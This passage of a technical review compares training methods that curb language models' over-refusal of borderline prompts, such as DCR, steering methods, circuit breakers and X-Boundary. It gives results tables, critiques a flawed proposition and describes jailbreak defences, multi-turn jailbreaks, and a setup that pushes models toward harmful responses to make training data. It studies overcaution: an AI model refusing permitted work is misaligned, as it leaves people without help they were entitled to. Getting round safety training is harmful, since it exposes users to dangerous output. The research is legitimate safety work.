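Lu and colleagues applied SCANS and Surgical to models that already had ordinary refusal training. The table shows compliance on XSTest separately because DCR trained on those prompts. The next column shows average compliance on CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest. "Safe responses" is the defence success rate. "Quality" is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answers to those of the model with ordinary refusal training, so the model with ordinary refusal training scores 50%.

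| Model and method | XSTest | Other four sets | Safe responses | MMLU | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 73% | 77.5% | 72% | 59% | 50.0% |
| With XSTest prompts added | 75% | 77.5% | 77% | 59% | 50.1% |
| Surgical | 81% | 67.5% | 78% | 59% | 40.2% |
| SCANS | 83% | 87.5% | 65% | 59% | 47.0% |
| DCR | 98% | 88.3% | 81% | 58% | 51.8% |
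| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 66% | 72.0% | 95% | 71% | 50.0% |
| With XSTest prompts added | 74% | 77.5% | 95% | 72% | 49.9% |
| Surgical | 93% | 88.0% | 93% | 71% | 35.7% |
| SCANS | 84% | 82.5% | 94% | 70% | 45.5% |
| DCR | 93% | 88.0% | 94% | 70% | 45.8% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 79% | 81.8% | 93% | 61% | 50.0% |
| With XSTest prompts added | 84% | 81.8% | 91% | 60% | 49.7% |
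| Surgical | 72% | 79.3% | 91% | 60% | 46.2% |
| SCANS | 84% | 88.3% | 88% | 60% | 45.5% |
| DCR | 93% | 91.5% | 91% | 59% | 46.0% |

On four prompt sets not used in training, the three models complied 11, 16 and 10 percentage points more often with DCR than with ordinary refusal training. Safe responses rose by 9 points on the smallest model and fell by 1 or 2 on the others. This is a large reduction in over-refusal for about 70 extra training steps. Chen and colleagues later trained three chat models with DCR and found smaller, less consistent gains.

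DCR's advantage over the best steering method is much less clear. On Qwen2.5-7B, Surgical matched DCR on both measures of compliance. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCANS came within a point of DCR on the four unfamiliar sets, though it gave far fewer safe responses. DCR was more consistent, whereas Surgical did worse than ordinary refusal training on the unfamiliar sets with two of the three models.

Some of that inconsistency may come from how Lu and colleagues ran the steering methods. Their version of Surgical also added a multiple of the true refusal vector, which raises refusal, and they tuned the strength of both edits for each model. This could explain why compliance on OR-Bench fell from 72% to 54% on Qwen2.5-1.5B while safe responses increased. They tuned SCANS to be about as safe as the other methods, but its safety level reached only 65% on the same model, so its compliance rate is hard to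 compare with DCR's.

Some of the safety test prompts come from the same sources as the harmful prompts the methods use. One of the five test sets, which Bianchi and colleagues call Q-Harm, consists of 100 questions from HH-RLHF, the source of all the harmful training prompts. A few of these questions are harmless, such as why *Breaking Bad* is bad. Another test set is AdvBench, from which SCANS and Surgical draw harmful prompts for their refusal vectors. Harmful prompts from entirely new sources would better test how well each method preserves wanted refusals.

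Adding XSTest prompts to refusal training had little effect, raising compliance by only 2 to 8 points even on XSTest itself. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the contrastive loss makes better use of the same prompts. They are probably right, but the baseline is weak because at most 250 borderline prompts were mixed with 21,000 other examples. Chen and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset from 26% to 66% without a contrastive loss, by training it on a mixture that was one-fifth borderline prompts. That model had already had safety training and initially refused far more, so the gains aren't directly comparable. A fairer baseline for DCR would train on the borderline examples more often.

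Compared with ordinary refusal training, DCR lowered average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge, including MMLU, by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.6 points on Llama-3-8B. The largest single drop was from 45% to 39%, for Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On Qwen2.5-7B the average rose by 1.8 points, because of gains of 6 and 8 points on two other sets of science questions. Lu and colleagues expected some decline, since nothing in the contrastive loss preserves what the model knows.

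Response quality also fell on the two larger models, where the judge preferred DCR's answers only about 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues say DCR gives better responses than both steering methods on the Qwen models. This clearly holds for Surgical, which scored 35.7% on the 7B model, but DCR led SCANS by only 0.3 points on that model.

### Refusal and coupling during training

Ordinary refusal training sharply reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance with borderline XSTest prompts. When Lu and colleagues applied DCR first, the model still learned to refuse harmful prompts, but its compliance with borderline ones stayed high throughout refusal training. Its refusal probability rose on harmful prompts and stayed about level on borderline and ordinary ones.

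Refusal rose on the harmful XSTest prompts, so the model must have learned more than a difference in style between DCR's two classes. The classes differ in style as well as harm, because the borderline prompts are handwritten test questions and the harmful ones come from conversations with an AI assistant. The model could therefore have reduced the contrastive loss just by telling the styles apart. But it would then have treated the harmful XSTest prompts, which are minimal rewrites of the harmless ones, as borderline, and refusal training on HH-RLHF prompts should hardly have affected them.

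The model could still have memorised the 250 borderline prompts, though memorisation alone can't explain its gains on the other four sets. The drop in coupling after the first stage may also reflect memorisation, because the borderline prompts used to measure it came from XSTest too.

DCR also prevented the rise in refusal probability on ordinary prompts, which is harder to explain because the contrastive loss compares only harmful and borderline prompts, and coupling between harmful and ordinary prompts changed little. The first stage may give harmful prompts such distinctive hidden states that the model can learn to refuse them with smaller changes to its weights. DCR would then reduce spillover partly by making refusal easier to learn. Comparing the size of the weight changes in refusal training with and without DCR would be a simple test.

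### Length of training and balance of classes

Lu and colleagues varied the number of passes in the contrastive stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B. ARC-Easy is one of the sets of science questions:

| Passes | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | ARC-Easy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 80% | 81% | 86% | 77% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 96% | 96% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 76% | 51.4% |
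| 3 | 98% | 98% | 83% or 93% | 86% | 86% | 75% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 44.3% |

Lu and colleagues report two OR-Bench figures for three passes, in different tables, and the lower one, 83%, is probably correct. Five passes gave higher compliance than three on the other four sets, and on OR-Bench too if 83% is correct, although the paper says three passes did best on all five. The better argument for stopping at three is that five passes lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 points and quality by 7.5.

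Most of the benefit came in the first pass, which took about 23 steps. Average compliance on the four unfamiliar sets was 77.5% without a contrastive stage, 85% after one pass, and 88.3% after three passes (using the lower OR-Bench figure). A developer worried about damaging the model could stop after one pass and lose about three percentage points of compliance.

The researchers also kept the 250 borderline prompts but varied the number of harmful ones. Average compliance on the same four sets was 83.5% with equal numbers, 88.3% with twice as many harmful prompts, 86% with three times as many and 84% with five times as many. They suggest that too few harmful prompts cover the class poorly, while too many dominate the loss. The second explanation is doubtful because the sampler balances the classes in every batch, whatever the ratio in the dataset.

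A larger dataset also means longer training. If the number of passes stayed at three, the five-to-one setting took about 140 steps, twice as many as the standard setting. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 70% in that setting, the same as after five passes over the standard data, so the extra steps may have caused the loss of knowledge. The extra steps don't explain the lower compliance, since compliance rose with more passes over the standard data.

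## When does separating hidden states limit spillover in theory?

DCR's contrastive stage pushes the hidden states of harmful and borderline prompts apart, on the theory that this also weakens the gradient coupling between them. Lu and colleagues offer a proof, but it contains an error, and simple examples show that the proposition is false as stated. DCR's experimental results don't depend on the proposition. A weaker result does hold, and it shows which other conditions are needed for separation to limit spillover. The counterexamples, numerical illustrations and list of conditions below are this report's own analysis.

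### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

The proposition concerns $\mathcal{K}(x', x)$, the matrix in the three-factor formula that measures how strongly training on prompt $x$ can affect the token scores on prompt $x'$. Lu and colleagues split the model at layer $\ell$, where the contrastive loss acts. The earlier layers turn a prompt into the hidden state $h_x$, and the later layers turn $h_x$ into scores for the first token of the response. Three matrices describe the effects of small changes:

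- $G_x$ gives the effect of the earlier layers' weights on the hidden state.
- $J_g(h_x)$ gives the effect of the hidden state on the scores.
- $H_0(x)$ gives the direct effect of the later layers' weights on the scores.

Proposition 1 states that

$$\|\mathcal{K}(x', x)\|_F \le c_\ell\, h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_x + \sqrt{c_\ell}\,\tau_\ell\big(\|G_{x'}\|_F + \|G_x\|_F\big) + \tau_\ell^2 + \Delta$$

The first term contains a *weighted inner product*. If the matrix $Q_\ell$ is diagonal, $h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_x$ multiplies the two hidden states entry by entry, weights each product and adds them up. The two terms with $\tau_\ell$ cover the later layers and vanish if those layers are frozen. The last term, $\Delta$, is an approximation error. Lu and colleagues conclude that any contrastive loss that reduces the weighted inner product also reduces the coupling, apart from this small error.

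They make four assumptions:

- **A1:** $\|J_g(h)\|_2^2 \le c_\ell$ for every hidden state $h$. A small change in the hidden state can have only a limited effect on the scores.
- **A2:** $\text{vec}(G_x) = T_\ell h_x + r_x$, with $\|r_x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ and $Q_\ell = T_\ell^\top T_\ell$. The entries of $G_x$, written out as one long vector, are nearly a fixed linear function of the hidden state.
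- **A3:** The later layers are frozen or barely change during the contrastive stage, so A1 continues to hold.
- **A4:** $\|H_0(x)\|_F \le \tau_\ell$ for every prompt. The later layers' weights have a limited direct effect on the scores. (The main text of the paper instead describes A4 as a limit on the size of hidden states, but the proof uses this version.)

A2 is the least plausible assumption. It implies that two prompts with the same hidden state at layer 13 have almost the same $G_x$, even if they share no words. But the first layer's part of $G_x$ depends directly on the words, so the error $\varepsilon$ could be large, and $\Delta$ with it. The matrix $T_\ell$ also depends on the earlier layers' weights. The contrastive stage changes those weights, so it may change the weighting $Q_\ell$ too.

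### The error in the proof

With the later layers frozen, the proof runs as follows:

1. By the chain rule, the coupling matrix is a product of four matrices. The first two are $J_g(h_{x'})$ and $G_{x'}$, and the last two are $G_x$ and $J_g(h_x)$ with their rows and columns swapped.
2. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so by A1 the coupling is at most $c_\ell \|G_{x'}\|_F \|G_x\|_F$.
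3. By A2, $\|G_x\|_F^2$ is approximately $h_x^\top Q_\ell h_x$, and likewise for $x'$.
4. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so $\|G_{x'}\|_F \|G_x\|_F$ is at most about half the sum of the two approximations in step 3. This half-sum is at least $h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_x$. Lu and colleagues infer that $\|G_{x'}\|_F \|G_x\|_F$ is at most about $h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_x$.
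5. Substituting this into step 2 gives the proposition.

The first two statements in step 4 are correct, but the inference from them is not. Knowing that 3 is less than 5 and that 5 is more than 2 doesn't make 3 less than 2. The inference in fact reverses the *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality*, which says that an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

$$h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_x \le \sqrt{h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell h_{x'}}\,\sqrt{h_x^\top Q_\ell h_x}$$

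The two sides are equal only if the hidden states point in the same direction under the weighting, and the contrastive stage is meant to produce the opposite.

The quickest counterexample uses opposite hidden states. If $h_{x'} = -h_x$ and A2 holds without error, the claimed upper bound is $-c_\ell\, h_x^\top Q_\ell h_x$. This is negative whenever $G_x$ isn't zero, so it can't be an upper bound on a norm.

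Real hidden states are rarely opposite, so an example with hidden states at right angles is more instructive. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for alarming wording and one for harmful intent. Each entry is a fixed property of the prompt multiplied by its own trainable weight, and both weights are 1. The later layers are frozen and use only the first entry, as the refusal score. A harmful prompt has the hidden state $(1, 1)$ and a borderline prompt has $(1, -1)$.

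This model satisfies all four assumptions exactly, with $c_\ell = 1$ and equal weights in $Q_\ell$. Training it to refuse the harmful prompt raises the first weight. If that weight rises to 1.1, the refusal score on both prompts rises from 1 to 1.1. The coupling is 1, the same as between the harmful prompt and itself, but by Proposition 1 it should be 0, because the inner product of the hidden states is 0. The contrastive loss would also treat the pair as fully separated.

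The valid steps of the proof show only that the coupling is at most about $c_\ell$ times the right-hand side of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This upper bound depends on the lengths of the hidden states and not on the angle between them, so increasing the angle doesn't lower it. Even if a correct upper bound did fall with separation, the coupling could still rise, for example from 1 to 2 while the bound dropped from 10 to 5.

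### Right angles under a different weighting

Proposition 1 also differs from Circle loss in using a weighted inner product, whereas the loss reduces ordinary cosine similarity. Lu and colleagues argue that as hidden states move closer to orthogonal in the ordinary sense, they also do so under any such weighting, unless $Q_\ell$ has "a highly pathological structure".

A mildly uneven weighting is enough to break this. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the vectors $h = (1, 1)$ and $h' = (1, -1)$ have an ordinary inner product of $1 - 1 = 0$ but a weighted one of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Cosine similarity and the weighted inner product can also move in opposite directions. If $h'$ changes from $(1, 7)$ to $(5, -5)$, its length stays the same and its cosine similarity with $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0, but the weighted inner product rises from 1.7 to 4.5. Only a weighting that is equal in every direction preserves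 all right angles, so the exception that Lu and colleagues allow for is the normal case.

Uneven weights arise in ordinary language models. Before each attention or MLP step, the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models divide the hidden state by the average size of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned factor. An inner product taken after this scaling weights each entry by the square of its factor, so factors of 1 and 0.32 would give weights of about 1 and 0.1.

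Cosine similarity can depend on very few entries. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of dimensions dominated it in every transformer language model tested. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar distortion in several language models, where a shared dominant direction raised the cosine similarities between hidden states of 128 unrelated Wikidata entities. A different inner product brought the angles close to 90 degrees. Neither paper measured $Q_\ell$, but both show that the choice of inner product matters. A contrastive loss might reduce cosine similarity mainly by changing a few dominant entries, whether or not refusal depends on them.

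Distance between hidden states is no better at predicting spillover. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier, in which a training step on one example strongly changes the prediction for a distant one. The points $(10, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ are far apart, but their inner product is 10, while the inner product of $(1, 0)$ with itself is only 1. Training on one class can therefore strongly affect another even when the two look far apart in a plot.

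### The coupling in each layer

An exact formula for coupling comes from looking at one weight matrix at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$ to get an output $s$. Let $r$ be the log-probability of refusal, and let the *backward signal* $b$ be the gradient of $r$ with respect to $s$. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $b_i a_j$. For two prompts, the inner product of these gradients factorizes:

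$$\sum_{i,j} (b_i a_j)(b'_i a'_j) = (b \cdot b')(a \cdot a')$$

For example, let $a = (1, 2)$, $b = (3, 1)$, $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives $6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16$. The shortcut gives the same result, $(a \cdot a')(b \cdot b') = 4 \times 4 = 16$.

A language model applies the same matrix at every token, so each pair of token positions contributes a term. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) derives this version in order to compute the influence of training examples without storing their gradients, and *AlphaToken* (2026) gives a short proof for individual tokens. Adding up the layers, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, gives

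$$\nabla r(x') \cdot \nabla r(x) = \sum_{l} \sum_{t,u} \big(a'_{l,t} \cdot a_{l,u}\big)\big(b'_{l,t} \cdot b_{l,u}\big)$$

where $l$ runs over the linear layers being trained, and $t$ and $u$ run over the tokens of $x'$ and $x$. These layers contain most of a model's weights. Other components, such as the learned factors above, add terms of their own.

Separating the hidden states at layer $\ell$ most directly shrinks the input products in the next layer. It has less control over the layers before, whose inputs the model computes before reaching layer $\ell$. Later layers receive the separated hidden states, but may make them similar again. The loss also doesn't directly control the backward signals. The following invented example uses one token position and keeps the backward signals fixed:

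| Layer | Inputs before | Inputs after | Backward signals | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Just after the separation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Total | | | | 1.62 | 0.98 |

The inputs just after the separation are almost at right angles, but the total coupling falls by only 40%.

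Token positions limit the effect further. Circle loss acts on one vector for each prompt, but the formula covers every pair of tokens. Some of those pairs can't be separated, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts both begin "How can I kill a", their hidden states are identical at those positions in every layer, whatever the weights. The same applies to the fixed instruction that Lu and colleagues placed before every prompt in the Qwen models. These positions can still contribute to the coupling, to the extent that later tokens attend to them.

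LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so at first only $B$ has a nonzero gradient. The coupling then depends on the inner product of $Aa$ and $Aa'$ rather than that of $a$ and $a'$. At rank 8, $A$ compresses an input with thousands of entries to eight numbers, and inputs at right angles typically end up with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 or −0.35. These errors vary in sign from matrix to matrix, so they partly cancel in the total coupling. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* cites a proof that the difference between the coupling under LoRA and under full fine-tuning is bounded.

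### Conditions for limiting spillover

The formula suggests four conditions under which separation at one layer would limit spillover:

1. The separation carries over into the later layers, and the remaining coupling through earlier layers and other tokens is small.
2. It lasts through refusal training.
3. It extends to prompts outside the contrastive training data.
4. The steps of refusal training are small enough for coupling to predict their effects.

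Proposition 1 addresses none of them fully. Its simplest form omits the later layers' weights because Lu and colleagues freeze those layers in the contrastive stage. But spillover arises during refusal training, and they don't state which layers LoRA changes then. If LoRA changes the later layers, $\tau_\ell$ is no longer zero, and the bound gains terms that separation doesn't necessarily reduce.

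Some evidence on the first condition is encouraging. Lu and colleagues may have estimated coupling from only the weights in the last few layers and the output layer. If so, the drop in coupling must have come from the hidden states reaching those weights, because the weights themselves hadn't changed. This suggests that the separation lasted to the end of the model, which matters because Chen and colleagues found that harmful and borderline prompts overlapped more in later layers. However, the estimate would then be little evidence about coupling through the earlier layers, the only coupling that the frozen form of Proposition 1 covers.

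The formula also suggests changing DCR to freeze the *earlier* layers during refusal training and train only the later ones. This would leave the hidden states at layer $\ell$ exactly as they were after the contrastive stage, and would remove the coupling through the earlier layers, where separation helps least. The change would need testing, because the later layers might still make the classes similar again, and a model with fewer trainable layers might learn to refuse less reliably.

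On the second condition, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared tables of coupling values at the start of fine-tuning and later. The values changed in size, but the cosine similarity between the tables could stay above 0.99. Cosine similarity can stay this high even when small entries change a lot, because large entries dominate it. Suppose that each of two classes has a coupling of 1 with itself and 0.1 with the other. If the coupling between the classes doubles to 0.2, the cosine similarity between the old and new tables is still 0.995.

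Refusal training might also restore some of the coupling. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a classifier tends to make coupling stronger within a class than between classes. DCR's second stage teaches the model to refuse some prompts and answer others, but it includes no borderline prompts, so those could become more strongly coupled to either group. Lu and colleagues measured coupling before and after the contrastive stage, but not during the refusal training that followed.

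The theory does not cover the third condition, because the contrastive loss controls only the pairs of prompts in its batches. DCR's gains on four unfamiliar sets of borderline prompts suggest that the separation extends beyond those pairs. Measuring coupling on prompts from those sets would test this directly.

As for the fourth condition, coupling comes from the first-order approximation that Ren and Sutherland used. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* also derives the second-order term, which grows with the square of the learning rate. This term combines the gradient of one training example with those of the whole batch, through the curvature of the loss on the test example. Training on a harmful prompt can therefore affect a borderline one even if their gradients are at right angles.

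AdamW creates a more immediate difficulty because it uses a separate step size for each weight, which turns the inner product of gradients into another weighted inner product. With relative step sizes of 1 and 0.1, gradients of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ again give 0.9 instead of 0. Ding and colleagues measured how well the plain inner product correlates with the actual contributions of training examples under Adam, a closely related algorithm. They report a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and about 0.74 in another, so the size of the problem is unclear. Their corrected measure, which accounts for Adam's scaling, reached a correlation above 0.99. Lu and colleagues could use a similar correction to estimate coupling during refusal training.

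Contrastive training alone can't ensure all of this, which is one reason to constrain the weight updates too. GOAL does this and gives a separate proposition for it.

### Beyond the first token

Proposition 1 covers only the first token of the response, but refusal training uses every token. In Ren's version of the three-factor formula for whole responses, the change at one token of $x'$ is a sum over all the tokens in the training response. If the refusal has 20 tokens, the change at the first token on a borderline prompt is a sum of 20 terms, and Proposition 1 includes only one of them.

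The other 19 may matter less than one would expect from their number. In the output layer, training on "cannot" as the second word of a refusal mainly raises the score of "cannot", not that of the refusal's first word. The effects through other layers are harder to predict.

The simplification is riskier when the model chooses between refusing and answering after the first token. If both refusals and answers often start with "I", the model chooses between "I cannot" and "I can" at the second token, using the hidden state at "I". DCR's contrastive stage trains on prompts without responses, so its loss never acts on that hidden state. The separation could still reach it through attention to the prompt, but a direct test would have to measure coupling at that hidden state too.

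### Differences within a class

A contrastive loss also pulls prompts of the same class together. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines the extreme case, *class collapse*, as zero variance within a class, which means all its members have the same hidden state. If all borderline prompts collapsed to one hidden state, later layers couldn't use it to tell a question about weeds from one about software. They could still get some of what distinguishes the prompts from other tokens through attention, but the model might answer less well.

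Coupling between classes can be low without collapse. Seleznova and colleagues studied classifiers in which coupling has one value for an example with itself, a lower value for any two examples of the same class, and a still lower value for any two examples of different classes. They proved that, under some further assumptions, the last-layer features of these classifiers collapse, but they also found that networks with this pattern don't always collapse. Their proof is for squared-error loss and classes of equal size, so it doesn't apply directly to DCR.

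Whether DCR's loss encourages collapse depends on which weights the code uses. With the weights printed in Lu and colleagues' paper, the loss stops pulling the hidden states of two prompts in the same class together once their cosine similarity reaches 0.75. If every pair in a large class had exactly that similarity and all hidden states had the same length, about a quarter of their total squared length would still reflect differences between prompts. With the original Circle loss weights, the pull weakens but continues until the hidden states point in the same direction.

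The length of training matters too. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) analyses a related contrastive loss that also uses class labels. Minimising that loss doesn't necessarily cause collapse, but the solution with the smallest norm does. Under ordinary gradient training, the model first learned features that distinguish subgroups within a class and later unlearned them.

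If DCR behaves similarly, stopping early should preserve more of the differences between prompts. Losing these differences could explain the decline in answer quality that Lu and colleagues saw after five passes through the contrastive data, but general damage to the model's knowledge could explain it equally well. Measuring the variance within each class after every pass would help distinguish the two explanations.

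## What do other hidden-state losses do differently?

DCR changes hidden states before the model learns to refuse, and compares prompts only with one another. Most other hidden-state losses act on chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and compare each hidden state with its own original value or with a fixed direction. ACTOR is meant to correct a model that over-refuses, while most of the others are meant to make a model harder to trick without making it refuse borderline prompts.

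### Circuit breakers and X-Boundary

Zou and colleagues introduced *circuit breakers* in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The method takes harmful prompts together with harmful responses and moves their hidden states away from where the original model put them, so that the model can't continue such a response coherently. Let $h$ be a hidden state in the original, frozen model and $h'$ the hidden state for the same text in the model being trained. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the loss as

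$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \alpha \, \|h_{\text{benign}} - h'_{\text{benign}}\|_2^2 + \beta \, \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{harmful}}, h'_{\text{harmful}})\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first term keeps benign hidden states in place, and the second pushes harmful ones until they are at right angles to their old positions. The loss does not specify where harmful states should end up, and it protects borderline prompts only if the benign data includes them.

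Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added a term for borderline prompts. They wanted to stop multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over a conversation that starts innocently. Their method uses three kinds of text: a harmful prompt with a harmful response ($x^h$), a harmful prompt with a refusal ($x^r$) and a borderline prompt with a helpful answer ($x^b$). The three losses, each averaged over a batch, are

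$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'(x^h), h(x^h))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'(x^r), h(x^b))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h'(x) - h(x)\|_2$$

The erase loss comes from circuit breakers. The separate loss pushes the hidden states of refusals, not those of harmful responses, away from those of borderline answers. The researchers expect erasure to move most harmful hidden states to where refusals are, so keeping refusals away from borderline answers should keep the harmful states away too. The separate loss pushes until refusals and borderline answers are at right angles (a cosine of 0), whereas the Circle loss in DCR's formula stops at a cosine of 0.25.

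The retain loss applies to ordinary conversations, borderline prompts with answers, and refusals, so it conflicts with the separate loss. If a refusal and a borderline answer start with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the refusal can't both stay in place and move to a right angle with the answer. To manage this conflict, training starts the erase and separate losses at full strength and gradually weakens them, while the retain loss starts at zero and grows. Most of the separation should therefore happen early.

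The borderline data consisted of 500 OR-Bench prompts with answers from GPT-4o. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with attack success on one multi-turn jailbreak and refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
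| None | 58.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| SFT on refusals | 19.5% | 27.2% | 42.3% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 20.0% | 28.3% | 17.3% | 41.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 23.6% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

Circuit breakers and X-Boundary reached the same attack success rate, so their refusal rates are directly comparable. On two other multi-turn attacks, their attack success rates were within half a point of each other. Averaged over the four harmless sets, circuit breakers raised refusal by 25.5 points and X-Boundary by 5.4. X-Boundary therefore had less spillover, but it still doubled refusal on PHTest.

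Part of the gain came from the borderline data and part from the loss. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by first adding the borderline prompts to the retain loss and then adding the separate loss. The data alone cut refusal on OR-Bench from 34.0% to 6.3%, which left little for the loss to improve, but those test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. On the other three sets, average refusal was 30.0% without borderline data, 23.8% with it and 14.0% with both the data and the separate loss, while attack success rose from 15.5% to 17.5%. This is good evidence that the loss has an effect beyond that of the data.

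The spillover from circuit breakers seems to depend on the harmful data. Erasing only single-turn harmful examples from Qwen2.5-7B raised refusal on XSTest from 6.0% to 9.2%, and adding the multi-turn conversations raised it to 20.4%. These conversations contain innocent-looking questions, so erasing them may disturb many harmless hidden states. This could also explain why Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found almost no spillover from circuit breakers on Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal on XSTest went from 10.9% to 11.3%.

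X-Boundary also worked on two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the one based on Llama, it cut attack success from 83.5% to 34.0%, while circuit breakers cut it only to 77.5%. With X-Boundary, the model refused only 2.4% of XSTest prompts. However, the paper reports the same refusal rates, to two decimal places, for both distilled models on all four harmless sets, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

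### A theorem about learning speed

Lu, Liu and colleagues support their method with a result from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Draw $k$ hidden states at random, draw another $k$, and find the smallest average distance that the first set would have to move to match the second. The *k-variance* is the expected value of that distance. According to their Proposition 1, if all the hidden states lie inside $n$ balls of radius at most $\Delta$, then

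$$\text{Var}_m < 48\Delta \quad \text{for all } m \le \frac{n}{(2\Delta)^2}$$

For example, with two balls of radius 0.01, the k-variance is below 0.48 for samples of up to 5,000. The researchers treat a low k-variance as a sign that a model will learn quickly, and argue that X-Boundary lowers the k-variance by tightening the clusters.

The bound doesn't address spillover, because it depends on the size of the clusters and not on the gap between them. It would still be 0.48 if the harmful and borderline clusters lay side by side. The theorem also assumes tight clusters instead of proving that X-Boundary produces them. In experiments, training with X-Boundary reached a chosen loss threshold 26% sooner on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B. This speedup saves computing time but doesn't affect which prompts the model refuses afterwards.

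### Triplet loss

Simko and colleagues identify two things missing from circuit breakers. No term separates the new benign hidden states from the new harmful ones, and no term groups the harmful ones together. Their *triplet loss* adds both by comparing distances. An example should be closer to a similar one than to a dissimilar one, by at least a margin $m$. If $\bar{h}'$ is the average new harmful hidden state in the batch and $d$ is a distance, the two parts are

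$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \bar{h}') + m_b\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \bar{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big)$$

(One equation in the paper has a harmful hidden state in place of the second $h'_b$. The version here follows the training algorithm, which fits the paper's description.)

Suppose a benign hidden state has moved 0.2 from its original position and is 0.5 from the harmful average. With a margin of 0.4, its loss is $0.2 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.1$, so training keeps adjusting it. If it were 0.7 from the harmful average, the loss would be 0. A benign hidden state can therefore drift a little if it is far enough from the harmful average. A third term limits changes to the model's output probabilities on benign text.

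The part of the loss for harmful prompts is designed to push their hidden states towards class collapse. Collapse matters less for harmful prompts than for borderline ones, because harmful prompts can all get much the same refusal.

The training data needs hidden states from a model complying with harmful requests, but chat models refuse most plain harmful requests. Simko and colleagues insert a small network at a random layer and train it to push the model towards harmful responses, then use the resulting hidden states as harder examples. Attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 5% for attacks that alter the model's input vectors directly, and from 14% to 0% for a strong text-based attack.

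The benign half of the training data was 10,000 ordinary conversations, so the triplet loss trains the model to separate harmful text from ordinary text, and borderline prompts could end up on either side. RepBend, a related method from 2025, shows the risk. It groups harmful hidden states without explicitly separating benign ones from them. When Chua and colleagues ran it, Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused all of them. The triplet loss does have a separating term, but it would probably need borderline prompts in the benign half to protect them reliably.

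### A shift scaled to each prompt

ACTOR, by Dabas and colleagues, uses the refusal direction as a guide. For a prompt with hidden state $a$ and a refusal direction $R$, the *projection* is the part of $a$ that lies along $R$:

$$\text{Proj}_R(a) = \frac{R \cdot a}{\|R\|^2} R$$

The target hidden state is $a - \alpha\,\text{Proj}_R(a)$ for a borderline or ordinary prompt and $a + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_R(a)$ for a harmful one. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its target. Training therefore moves harmful prompts towards refusal and the others away from it, with larger shifts for prompts that lie further along the refusal direction. Shifting every prompt by the same amount made the model produce nonsense.

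They motivate the scaling with a simple model of refusal. Suppose the model refuses whenever $R \cdot a$ exceeds a threshold $d$. The shortest way to bring a wrongly refused prompt to the boundary is to move it along $R$. Setting $R \cdot (a + \beta R) = d$ and solving for $\beta$ gives

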